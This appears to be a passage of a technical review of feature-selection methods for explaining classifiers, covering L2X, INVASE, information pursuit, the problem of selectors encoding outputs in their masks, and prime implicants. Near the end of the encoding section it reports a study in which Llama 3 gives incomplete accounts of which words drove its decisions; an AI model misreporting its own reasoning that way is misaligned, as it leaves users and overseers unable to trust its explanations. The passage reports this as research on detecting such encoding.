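3. Draw the random numbers and compute the soft mask V.
4. Multiply the input by V and give the result to the predictor.
5. Compare the predictor's probabilities with the classifier's by cross-entropy, and adjust both networks to reduce it.

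After training, the program explains an input by running the selector once and showing the k features with the highest scores. It draws no random numbers and doesn't need the classifier. LIME and SHAP run the classifier thousands of times for each explanation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, L2X took less time than either to explain 10,000 inputs, even counting its training time. Someone who wants only a few explanations gains less, because every new classifier requires training a new selector.

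#### Results from 2018

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial data sets with ten features each, where they knew which features were relevant. L2X ranked the relevant features better than five other methods on two sets, including the one in which the relevant features change from input to input. On a version of exclusive-or, it tied for first place with SHAP and DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. L2X can solve this case because it judges features together. Nearly every method did well on the last set. The researchers set k to the true number of relevant features, which a real user wouldn't know.

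They then used L2X to explain a small convolutional network that labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X chose ten from each. When all the other words were replaced by zeros, the network made the same decision on about 91% of the test reviews. Human readers who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% for readers of the full reviews. For a second network, L2X chose one sentence per review. From that sentence alone, the network made the same decision on about 85% of reviews, and human readers agreed with the network on 77.4%.

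The last test used handwritten 3s and 8s from the MNIST collection. When L2X kept only four of each image's 49 patches, or 64 of 784 pixels, the classifier's decision stayed the same for 95.8% of images. Guessing between the two digits would be right about half the time.

These percentages measure something slightly different from the information L2X maximises, because they come from running the classifier with the hidden features set to zero rather than averaging over realistic values for them. A selector could gain or lose points because the classifier reacts oddly to zeros.

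### Letting the number of features vary

L2X selects the same number of features for every input, though one rejected applicant may need a single feature to explain the decision and another may need two. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) also criticise such selectors for explaining only one class at a time. Their method, AIM, gives each feature a separate weight for every class. It learns these weights from how the classifier labels altered copies of the input, and uses the same lower bound as L2X only to generate useful copies.

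In *INVASE*, Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) let the number of visible features vary by penalising each one. According to *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022), the selector minimises the divergence between the label probabilities given the whole input and those given the visible features, plus a penalty λ for each visible feature. The selector gives each feature its own probability of being shown and makes a separate random draw for each, so the total is not fixed.

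The mask consists of exact zeros and ones, which again blocks the gradient. INVASE therefore trains its selector by trial and error, using two more networks. The predictor receives the masked input, and the baseline receives the whole input. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) explains that the difference between their losses guides the selector. If the predictor does almost as well as the baseline, the selector becomes more likely to choose that mask again. Comparing the two losses keeps the selector from being penalized for inputs that are hard to predict even with every feature visible.

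The loan classifier shows how λ works when log loss measures the information. With λ = 0.3 bits, applicants without a steady income get one feature and all others get two, which is exactly as many as it takes to determine each decision. With λ = 0.5 bits, applicants who get a loan see only their steady income, and the applicant with income but no security gets no explanation. Refusals are more common than approvals, so a reader who sees no features already expects a refusal, and no feature adds enough information to offset the penalty. A bank that has to justify refusals would need a smaller penalty or a minimum number of features.

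INVASE also has to be modified to explain an existing classifier. Its predictor learns from the true labels, so *Explaining by Removing* treats that predictor as the model INVASE explains. To explain a bank's classifier, INVASE would have to be trained with that classifier's decisions as the labels.

### Choosing the next feature from the values already seen

Another approach chooses features one at a time and looks at each value before choosing the next. At every step it picks the feature with the largest

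I(Y; X_j | X_S = x_S) = H(Y | X_S = x_S) − average of H(Y | X_S = x_S, X_j),

where the average is over the possible values of X_j. Ordinary greedy selection averages over the values of the features in S, whereas this rule uses the values of the input at hand, so different inputs get different features.

For the loan classifier, the rule always starts with x1. If the applicant has no steady income, the decision is certain and the explanation ends. Otherwise the rule shows x2, which removes 0.311 of the remaining 0.811 bits on average, and shows x3 only if the applicant has no savings. Explanations contain 1.75 features on average, compared with 1.5 for a selector that sees the whole input first, but they avoid output encoding because the visible values alone determine which feature comes next.

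The method goes back to Geman and Jedynak, who used it in 1996 to track roads in satellite images. Its later names include information pursuit, dynamic feature selection and active feature acquisition. Much of the research concerns what to measure next, for example which test to give a patient. The classifier then receives only the selected features, so its decision depends entirely on the sequence of their values. To explain an existing classifier in this way, one would train the method on that classifier's outputs.

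#### Finding the next feature without a model of the data

Early versions used a generative model to estimate the information that each feature would add. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) and *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Covert, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, which trains a network, the selector, to pick the next feature directly. If the predictor is perfect, its expected log loss after seeing feature j is H(Y | X_S = x_S, X_j), so the most informative next feature is the one that gives the lowest expected loss. Choosing ten of 784 pixels takes ten runs of the selector, whereas estimating the information of every remaining pixel at each step takes nearly 8,000 calculations.

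Covert and colleagues train their selector with the same Gumbel-softmax trick as L2X, but give it only the values seen so far. They tested it on six tabular datasets with budgets of one to ten features. The scores below are average AUROCs, the percent chance that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50 for guessing.

| Task | Best fixed set | Information estimated with a generative model | Trained selector |
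|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 92.3 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| Particle identification | 92.8 | 88.9 | 94.5 |
| Diabetes | 95.9 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Bleeding risk | 71.3 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| Need for a breathing tube | 83.1 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| Response to fluids | 83.3 | 80.3 | 86.6 |

The trained selector did best on all six tasks, although its lead over the best fixed set was only 0.1 points for diabetes. The generative model did worse than a good fixed set on every task, so adapting to the input doesn't help if the choices are poor. On MNIST with all ten digits, the trained selector reached nearly 90% accuracy using ten pixels, about ten points more than the best alternative.

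#### Knowing when to stop

A selector that only picks the next feature doesn't indicate whether that feature is worth showing. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, train a network to estimate how much information each feature would add. The network in their method, DIME, learns to predict how much the predictor's log loss will fall when it is given one more feature.

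The fall in log loss for a single input can misrepresent how much information a feature adds, but the average fall across inputs equals it. Suppose a loan applicant has a steady income and the next feature is savings. For applicants who have savings, the log loss falls by 0.415 bits. For those with neither savings nor a guarantor it falls by 1 bit, and for those with only a guarantor it rises by 0.585 bits. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average fall is 0.311 bits, which is the information that savings add.

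With these estimates, the same trained networks can stop selecting features after a fixed number, when the output is certain enough, or when no remaining feature offers enough information for its cost. Gadgil and colleagues prove that the best rule for meeting a budget on average across inputs performs better than the best rule for meeting it on every input. For example, a patient whose condition would stay uncertain after any number of tests should have few, which leaves more tests for patients they can help. The cost-based stopping rule is not the best possible rule for meeting an average budget, but in their experiments it did better than selecting a fixed number of features.

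On MNIST, DIME exceeded 90% accuracy with about ten pixels on average. On Imagenette, ten classes of photographs from ImageNet, it reached nearly 97% with about 15 of 196 patches. Vision transformers, networks that can relate distant parts of an image, worked much better than convolutional networks as the basis for both the predictor and the estimates.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) also trains the stopping decision. At each step, one network makes a prediction, selects the next feature and outputs a probability of stopping.

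#### The cost of looking one step ahead

Greedy selection, which chooses the most informative next feature, doesn't always give the shortest explanation. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) constructs an example with d ordinary features and an indicator that identifies which of them equals the label. It is best to read the indicator first and then the feature it identifies. But the indicator alone carries no information about the label, while each ordinary feature carries a little (about 0.007 bits if there are ten and each is a fair bit). Greedy selection therefore starts with a random ordinary feature and usually needs three features instead of two. To fix this, the paper takes into account the values that other hidden features might have.

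Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the final result of a series of choices, could in principle learn the better plan. But it did worse than looking one step ahead in experiments by Covert and colleagues and by Gadgil and colleagues, probably because it is harder to train.

An explanation can also use the classifier's output on the whole input, which these rules ignore. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares conditional mutual information with a rule that picks the feature that brings the prediction closest to the full one. The formulas differ only in how they weight the labels. Mutual information uses the labels' probabilities given the features seen so far and the new one, so it favors features that make a reader more certain, whether or not the reader is certain of the right output. The other rule uses the probabilities given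 the whole input, so it favors features that make the reader more certain of the right output.

#### Questions instead of pixels

Information pursuit often replaces raw features with questions that people can understand, such as whether a bird has a striped wing. It repeatedly selects the most informative question and records the answer, stopping when no question would add information. *Foundations of Interpretable AI* gives two examples of suitable data, one with more than 200 bird species and over 300 attributes, and the other with 200 diseases and 326 symptoms.

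Writing and answering so many questions by hand takes a lot of work. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write the questions and CLIP, a model that matches text to images, to answer them. CLIP's scores don't separate clearly into yes and no, so the researchers later trained a small network to answer the questions. It takes 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 1.52 for BLIP-2, a larger model. Wrong answers remain a risk, because a series of questions can look convincing even if the answers don't describe the image.

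*IP-CRR* (2025) applies the method to chest radiology reports, classifying each one from a series of questions and answers. In principle, the trained version selects the same questions as exact information pursuit. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) notes that this equivalence assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and that real networks may select slightly different questions.

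Recent work reduces the data needed for each new task. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) trains one model for many tasks, and the model adapts to a new task from examples in its input. The paper proves that the model's ideal choice is the most informative next feature, even if some values are missing from the training data. *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation* (2026) gets the probabilities from a language model instead of a table of past cases. The information it computes therefore depends on the language model's probabilities for the task, and may be wrong if they are.

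### The sizes reached by 2026

The largest images in these studies have 224 × 224 pixels. DIME divides each of these images into 196 patches and sorts the images into as many as 100 classes. L2X explained reviews of up to 400 words. INVASE still serves as a benchmark on much smaller problems. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, compares a new method with INVASE on three artificial tables, using 100 rows for the comparison and decision trees as the model.

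This work mainly uses large language models to write questions or supply probabilities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses mutual information to explain language models themselves, but it scores five words that another method has already ranked, so it does not have to search for the set.

*Foundations of Interpretable AI* names heavy computation as the reason that methods for selecting feature sets are not widely used at large scale. For a trained selector, most of this computation happens during training, before the first explanation. A text of 10,000 words has about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten words, and the trained selector can rank the words in one run without listing the sets. But during training, the predictor has to learn what a large model would answer from almost any ten of those words. Where the predictor fails, the selector learns to avoid words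 that may matter to the model.

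## Checking that the chosen values, not the choice itself, carry the information

With output encoding, a selector's choice of features can reveal the output even when the values shown are useless. Karner gives an example with two features, x1 and x2, which are independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a classifier that returns their product. The selector shows x1 if the output is 1 and x2 if it is −1. Neither value alone carries any information about the product, but the explanation carries the full 1 bit, because anyone who knows the selector's rule can tell the output from which feature is shown.

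L2X trains a predictor together with its selector, and the predictor can learn this rule, so its log loss falls to zero and training seems to have succeeded. A person who reads "x2 = 1" without knowing the rule will wrongly conclude that this value accounts for the output.

### Splitting the information in two

The predictor receives a masked input, which consists of the visible values X_S and the mask, the pattern that shows which set S the selector chose. Two probabilities of the output matter here. P(Y | X_S) is its probability among all inputs that share the visible values, whatever the selector would show for them. P(Y | X_S, S) is its probability among only those inputs for which the selector also chose S. The information in the masked input is the average of log₂ [P(Y | X_S, S) / P(Y)], and

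log₂ [P(Y | X_S, S) / P(Y)] = log₂ [P(Y | X_S) / P(Y)] + log₂ [P(Y | X_S, S) / P(Y | X_S)].

Averaging both sides over all inputs gives Karner's split:

I(masked input; Y) = I(X_S; Y) + I(S; Y | X_S).

The first term is the information in the values, and the second is the information that the mask adds. In the product example, the first is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. If every input gets the same set, the mask adds nothing and the first term is the ordinary mutual information. If the set varies, the first term is H(Y) minus the average log loss of a reader who knows how inputs vary but not how the selector works. The first term can then be negative if the selector tends to show values that suggest the wrong output.

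Chen and colleagues omit the second term in their theorem that picking the best set for each input also maximises the information in the masked input. Their proof equates the probability of a masked input with P(x_S), the probability of its visible values, when it should use P(x_S, S), the joint probability of those values and the choice of S. The product example disproves the theorem. With one feature visible, both outputs are equally probable whichever feature it is, so always showing feature 1 counts as a best choice for every input. But the masked input then carries 0 bits of information about the output, compared with 1 bit under the encoding selector. Karner proves that the theorem does hold for I(X_S; Y), the information in the values.

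A mask can carry up to log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible masks. There are 12,870 ways to show 8 of 16 features, which gives up to 13.65 bits. Showing a single one of 784 pixels gives up to 9.6 bits. A label from ten classes needs at most 3.3 bits, so either kind of mask could encode it.

### Digits recognised from one pixel

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to select one pixel (k = 1) from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel alone. No single pixel's value can distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had recognised each digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it picked.

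They prove that showing one feature is always enough to reveal the class through the choice of feature, if the classifier returns a label f(X) and there are at least as many features as classes. The selector reserves one feature for each class and shows only that feature, and the predictor identifies the class from which feature is shown. A penalty for each visible feature, as in INVASE, makes this problem worse because every longer explanation scores lower than the one-feature code. If the classifier instead draws its label from class probabilities, the selector can use different masks to encode different lists of probabilities.

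A selector can also encode only part of the decision in its choice of features. In an artificial data set from Chen and colleagues, the first feature determines whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or 6 to 9. The selector can leave out the first feature because the predictor can infer it from which group is visible. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of dying. An explanation that shows only the scan hides why the scan mattered. Jethani and colleagues prove that, when each branch uses a different set of features, joint training with a penalty per feature favours leaving out any feature that only decides the branch.

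### Testing with a predictor that has never seen the selector

Jethani and colleagues detect encoding with EVAL-X, a predictor trained on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden, regardless of the input. EVAL-X estimates P(Y | X_S), and because the masks are random, they contain no code for it to learn. The test for a selector is to compare the accuracy of its own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same explanations.

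Their selector, REAL-X, learns from a predictor of the same kind, which never adapts to the selector. As a control, they built BASE-X, which trains both networks jointly but otherwise works like REAL-X. The table shows the results for handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
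| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

Giving every image the same label would also achieve an accuracy of about 11.4%. The difference between REAL-X and BASE-X comes from training the predictor separately. On chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts, where guessing is right about half the time, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the explanations for 50 of these X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57).

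EVAL-X is only an estimate. On artificial tables with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues compared it with 2,048 separate models, one for each possible set of features. Its AUROC was lower by at most 0.027, and REAL-X ranked first in both tests. Images are harder for EVAL-X because hiding each of 784 pixels with probability 1/2 leaves about 392 visible and practically never fewer than 300, so it was not trained on images with one visible pixel. It may therefore have underestimated what that pixel's value conveys, although no predictor could get near 96% from the value alone.

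Deciding how large a drop in accuracy should raise suspicion is also difficult. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) sets the threshold at 10%. That threshold would detect the paper's example, a selector that shows a full stop for every text it classifies as positive and a comma for every text it classifies as negative, but it would miss many omitted branching features. On one artificial data set of Jethani and colleagues, INVASE left out the branching feature for 59% of inputs, but its accuracy fell only from 71.3% with its own predictor to 66.8% with EVAL-X. L2X left the feature out for 76% of inputs, and its accuracy was slightly higher with EVAL-X than with its own predictor.

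### When trained selectors encode

Karner looked for encoding in six linear models, each with 16 independent, normally distributed features. For every set size from 1 to 15 he trained ten L2X selectors, then trained one new predictor on the full explanations and another on the masks alone. Any feature in such a model can raise or lower the output, depending on the sign of its value, so the masks alone should be useless for predicting the output.

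For small sets, encoding was very strong as long as the k most important features accounted for less than half of the output's variance. With 16 equally important features, it stayed strong up to k = 7. With six dominant features, it stayed strong up to k = 3, and at those sizes the masks alone predicted the output about as well as the full explanations did. Encoding in that model disappeared at k = 6. Karner suspects this is because showing the six dominant features is then clearly the best choice for almost every input, which leaves no variation in the masks to carry a code. The one-half threshold is based on six linear models, and it is unclear how to apply it to classifiers in which a feature has no single weight.

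Karner also computed the log loss of every possible set and picked the best one for each input. The masks from this exact search did not help predict the output at all. But exact search was possible only because the models had few features and a known conditional distribution.

Two attempts to reduce encoding in the trained selectors were disappointing. Training the predictor first on random masks and then freezing it, the idea behind REAL-X, did not noticeably reduce encoding and sometimes increased it. Adding an adversary trained to predict the output from the mask reduced encoding, but made training unstable and the explanations less informative. The first result conflicts with the findings of Jethani and colleagues, and Karner has no firm explanation for it. One difference is that his models return a number, while theirs return a class.

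### Is all information in the mask illegitimate?

Even an exact search can leave information in the mask. For the loan classifier, showing each applicant the single best feature gives 0.747 bits in the values. A reader who knows how the selector works can infer more. The selector shows lack of savings for the only applicant who is refused despite a steady income, so when it shows "steady income", the applicant always gets the loan. The masked input carries the full 0.954 bits, and the mask accounts for the remaining 0.208.

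This selector chose each set only for the information in its values and gained nothing from the extra information. It still encodes by the definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024). An explanation method encodes if, for some set S and values x_S that occur with positive probability, the output depends on whether the selector chose S, even when x_S is known. In terms of the split, I(S; Y | X_S) is above zero. If I(S; Y | X_S) is zero, the explanation contains every informative feature that influenced the choice.

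Allowing the loan selector two features removes the problem, because the values it shows then determine every decision and the mask adds no information. More generally, Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation method with the best possible EVAL-X score, measured by log loss, does not encode. But a size limit often makes that score unattainable, and an encoding method can then score better than one that does not encode.

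The example has three fair bits, a, b and c. The output equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and b 90% of the time when c is 0. If only one feature can be shown, the best EVAL-X score comes from showing a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The shown values then carry 0.363 bits about the output, and the mask adds 0.168 because it reveals c. If a is always shown, the mask adds no information, but the value of a carries only 0.119 bits.

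REAL-X makes the same choice. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, where the colour on the left determines which animal picture on the right, upper or lower, decides the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and left out the colour for every image.

To rule this out, STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a constant α times the average information that the output carries about whether the selector chose S, given the visible values. If α is large enough, every method that does not encode ranks above every method that does. The table gives the STRIPE-X scores on the animal images in nats, with α = 20. Higher scores are better.

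| What the explanation shows | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant animal | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position reveals the label | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

A method that doesn't encode cannot score below −H(Y), which is −0.69 nats here, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. But α also multiplies estimation errors, so with α = 20, an error of 0.01 nats in the penalty's information term changes the score by 0.2.

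Puli and colleagues used this threshold to test explanations written by the language model Llama 3. They gave it short film reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. They asked the model to list every word it had based its choice on. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

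A strict ban on information in the mask can rank a useless explanation above an informative one. In the example with three bits, c alone carries 0 bits, yet with a large α, always showing c ranks above showing a or b, whose values carry 0.363 bits. Many readers would prefer the informative value, especially if they were told that another feature had determined which one to show. But a person who wants to change a decision may need to know about the feature that the selector left out.

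Information in the mask is clearly a fault when it replaces information in the values, as with the single pixels, or when it hides a feature that the reader needs. In other cases, it seems enough to count only I(X_S; Y) toward the explanation and report the information in the mask separately. To keep information out of the mask entirely, one can choose features one at a time, using only the values already visible.

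### Random values in place of zeros

Where L2X and INVASE put zeros, *Hide&Seek* puts random values. Its selector gives each feature a weight m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

m × (the feature's value) + (1 − m) × (a random value of the same feature from the data).

The weights change smoothly, so gradient descent can train both networks together. A penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to use fewer features.

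According to the paper, encoding would be impossible if the random values came from the conditional distribution of the hidden features and every weight were 0 or 1, because the predictor's inputs would then be distributed like real ones. This is true if the mask doesn't depend on the input, but a selector's mask does. Suppose the output is a single fair bit, and the selector shows the bit when it is 0 and hides it when it is 1. If a fixed marker replaces the hidden bit, the predictor gets 1 bit of information. If a random bit replaces it, the predictor still gets 0.311 bits, because it can only receive a 1 if the original was 1. Hiding the bit at random half the time, with the same random replacement, would give 0.189 bits. Random replacement therefore makes encoding much less useful but does not prevent it. The paper acknowledges a similar gap for knockoffs, another artificial replacement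 it tested.

In practice, *Hide&Seek* draws each replacement independently, and its experiments showed no sign of encoding. The clearest test uses a branching feature of which only the sign matters. The paper proves that a jointly trained selector can hide such a feature whenever it has one particular sign, and the predictor will infer that sign from the feature being hidden. If both signs are equally common, the selector can hide the feature for half of all inputs without reducing accuracy. INVASE found the feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while the median for both REAL-X and *Hide&Seek* was 100%.

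The main benchmark uses six artificial data sets, each with 11 independent features. In the first three, the same features matter for every input. In the last three, feature 11 determines which others matter. Each cell below gives the percentage of relevant features that the method found, followed by the percentage of its chosen features that were irrelevant. The figures are medians of 20 runs.

| Data set | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | L2X | SHAP | LIME | Random forest |
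|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 30 / 70 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 |
| 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 75 / 25 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 3 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 43 / 57 | 92 / 8 | 96 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| 4 | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 44 / 65 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 67 / 40 |
| 5 | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 53 / 57 | 74 / 38 | 50 / 54 | 67 / 40 |
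| 6 | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 53 / 47 | 72 / 28 | 51 / 49 | 60 / 40 |

The random forest, which chooses one set for all inputs, is perfect on the first three data sets and falls behind on the rest. INVASE falls short on the last three almost entirely because it misses the branching feature. If it had found that feature every time, it would have found more than 99% of the relevant features. *Hide&Seek* also took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 inputs, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and over an hour for INVASE.

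The figures for rival methods depend heavily on who trained them. When Jethani and colleagues tested L2X on the formulas used in data sets 4 to 6, it found 79% to 81% of the relevant features, compared with 44% to 53% in *Hide&Seek*. They tuned the number of features that L2X shows, whereas *Hide&Seek* fixed it at five. On data sets 4 and 5, five is too many for half of the inputs, which have only three relevant features.

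*Hide&Seek* did less well with real, strongly correlated features. The next test used features from the records of 30,000 credit card holders, including bills and payments from consecutive months, and labels generated with the same six formulas, with age as the branching feature.

| Formula | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 22 |
| 2 | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
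| 3 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 63 / 11 |
| 4 | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| 5 | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| 6 | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

With the branching formulas, 28% to 39% of the features that *Hide&Seek* chose were irrelevant, up from 3% or 4% when the features were independent. INVASE was clearly better on the second formula. Some of these errors may be harmless for an explanation based on mutual information. If two monthly bills are nearly the same, they carry nearly the same information about the label, but the benchmark counts only the one in the formula as correct.

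### What the lower bound still guarantees

The usual lower bound on information about the label is the label's entropy minus a predictor's average log loss on new inputs. It bounds the information in the chosen values only if the same features are chosen for every input. If the choice depends on the input, it bounds the information in the whole masked input, including the mask. In the product example, a predictor that has learned the code gives a bound of 1 bit, even though the values carry 0 bits.

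Karner's proof that the bound applies to the information in the values fails when the selector has looked at the input. The proof assumes that the outputs follow P(Y | X_S) once the values are visible, but with such a selector they follow P(Y | X_S, S). His own product example contradicts the result.

Training the predictor on random masks doesn't restore the guarantee. If its probabilities are exactly P(Y | X_S), the calculation gives the information in the values, but errors in the predictor can make the result too high or too low. Suppose that, for the loan selector with one feature, the predictor puts the chance of a loan at 0.9 for applicants with a steady income, when the correct figure is 0.75. The selector shows a steady income only for applicants who get the loan, so the mistake raises the score from 0.747 to 0.846 bits. On randomly masked inputs where a steady income is the only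 visible value, the same mistake raises the average log loss from 0.811 to 0.944 bits. It is therefore important to test the predictor on random masks before using it to judge a selector.

### A procedure for checking a selector

The following checks need only the classifier, the trained selector and enough inputs to set several groups aside.

1. Train a predictor on the classifier's outputs, using random masks of the same sizes as the explanations. Mark hidden features with a value that no real feature takes, so that the predictor cannot confuse "hidden" with zero. Then compare its probabilities with the actual outputs on new, randomly masked inputs.
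2. Run the selector on new inputs and score its explanations with this predictor. The label's entropy minus the average log loss estimates I(X_S; Y), the information in the values.
3. Train a second predictor on the selector's own masked inputs and test it on another new group. This predictor can learn any code that the selector uses. The amount by which its log loss is lower than the first predictor's estimates the mask's share, I(S; Y | X_S).
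4. Train a third predictor on the masks alone. If it predicts new outputs better than the label frequencies do, the masks carry information.
5. Repeat the whole process, including the training of the selector, on artificial data for which the right answer is known.

The test on masks alone is simple, but neither a positive nor a negative result is conclusive. The exact loan selector's masks carry 0.092 bits, although that selector is not at fault. In the example with bits a, b and c, the mask reveals only c, which carries no information about the output until a or b is visible. The test therefore detects nothing, while comparing the first two predictors would detect the 0.168 bits that the mask adds.

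Two kinds of artificial data are especially useful. For the product of two features with k = 1, the values carry 0 bits whatever the selector does, so a clearly positive score in step 2 means the first predictor is faulty. For data with a branching feature, k should be large enough to include that feature and all those in the longest branch. If the selector then selects the branching feature for only about half of the inputs, it is probably using the feature's absence as a signal.

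## Prime implicants, for when the set must guarantee the decision

Mutual information is an average over inputs, so a feature set can score close to the maximum and still leave some decisions undetermined. Someone who has to defend a single decision may want features that guarantee it. An implicant is a set of feature values in an input x that fixes the output, whatever the values of the other features. A prime implicant is an implicant that no longer fixes the output if any one of its features is removed. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed prime implicants as explanations of a classifier's decisions. Other researchers call them abductive explanations or sufficient reasons, though some also use "sufficient reason" for implicants that are not prime.

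The three-bit loan classifier, f(x) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), has these prime implicants:

| Input | Decision | Prime implicants |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | loan | {1,2} |
| (1,0,1) | loan | {1,3} |
| (1,1,1) | loan | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| (1,0,0) | refusal | {2,3} |
| (0,0,0) | refusal | {1} and {2,3} |
| (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) | refusal | {1} |

The applicant who has nothing, (0,0,0), gets two explanations of different sizes, because the missing income and the missing security would each have led to a refusal. A prime implicant contains no unnecessary features, but it can still be much larger than the smallest implicant. For example, suppose a classifier returns 1 when feature 1 is present or when all the other features are. An input with every feature present then has one prime implicant that contains only feature 1 and another that contains all the other features.

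Shih and colleagues computed every prime implicant of a classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican there were 30, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. Across all decisions there were 506, each containing 9 to 13 votes. Even the shortest explanations therefore list more than half of the classifier's features.

### Deleting features one at a time

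A program can find a prime implicant in four steps:

1. Start with all the features of x, which certainly fix the output.
2. Remove one feature and search for a counterexample, an input that shares the remaining values with x but gets a different output.
3. If a counterexample exists, put the feature back for good. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

One pass is enough. Adding features to an implicant always gives another implicant, so a feature that cannot be removed early in the pass still cannot be removed later, when fewer features remain. The result depends on the order in which features are tried. For (0,0,0), the order 1, 2, 3 gives {2,3}, and the reverse order gives {1}.

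Searching for a counterexample is the hard part, since 30 hidden yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. Researchers use a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical formulas. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the formulas for boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The formulas encode which thresholds lead to each leaf of each tree and how much that leaf contributes to the total. The solver then looks for an input with the same visible values whose total gives another class. If none exists, the visible features guarantee the class, but the model's confidence can still vary with the hidden features.

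Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, summarise the computation required. Testing whether a set is an implicant is co-NP-complete. One run of the classifier confirms a counterexample, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. The number of solver calls needed to find a prime implicant grows only polynomially with the number of features.

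With numerical features, explaining a patient's prediction by "age 65 and weight 85 kg" doesn't cover a person of 66. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) replace the values with intervals in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*. If the model predicts a high risk of disease for everyone who is at least 60 years old and weighs at least 80 kg, and for no one else, those two conditions are the widest valid explanation for this patient.

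Their method alternates between two solvers. The first proposes the largest region around the input that contains no known counterexample, and the second searches that region for a new counterexample to the ensemble's decision. The first region in which the second solver finds none is the most general explanation. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of values each can take, but Izza and colleagues report that the method works in practice.

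### Implicants leave no uncertainty

If the classifier returns a label f(X) and every input has positive probability, x_S fixes the output exactly when the conditional entropy H(f(X) | X_S = x_S) is zero. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose x_S fixes the output. All inputs that share these values then get the same label, so that label has probability 1 and the entropy is zero.
- Suppose x_S does not fix the output. Some input z then shares the visible values but gets a different label. Since z has positive probability, both labels do too, and the entropy is above zero.

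An implicant therefore also has a precision of 1 and a log loss of 0. If a single set S leaves no uncertainty on average, so that I(f(X); X_S) reaches its maximum H(f(X)), the values of S form an implicant for every input. A short explanation usually can't achieve this. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), only one minimal set does, and it contains every feature that can ever change the output, which for the loan classifier means all three.

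### Inputs that cannot occur

The first half of the proof holds for any distribution, but the second fails if the counterexample z has probability zero. For example, if one feature is an exact copy of the feature the classifier uses, knowing the copy leaves no uncertainty about the decision. The copy still isn't an implicant, because someone could enter different values for the two features.

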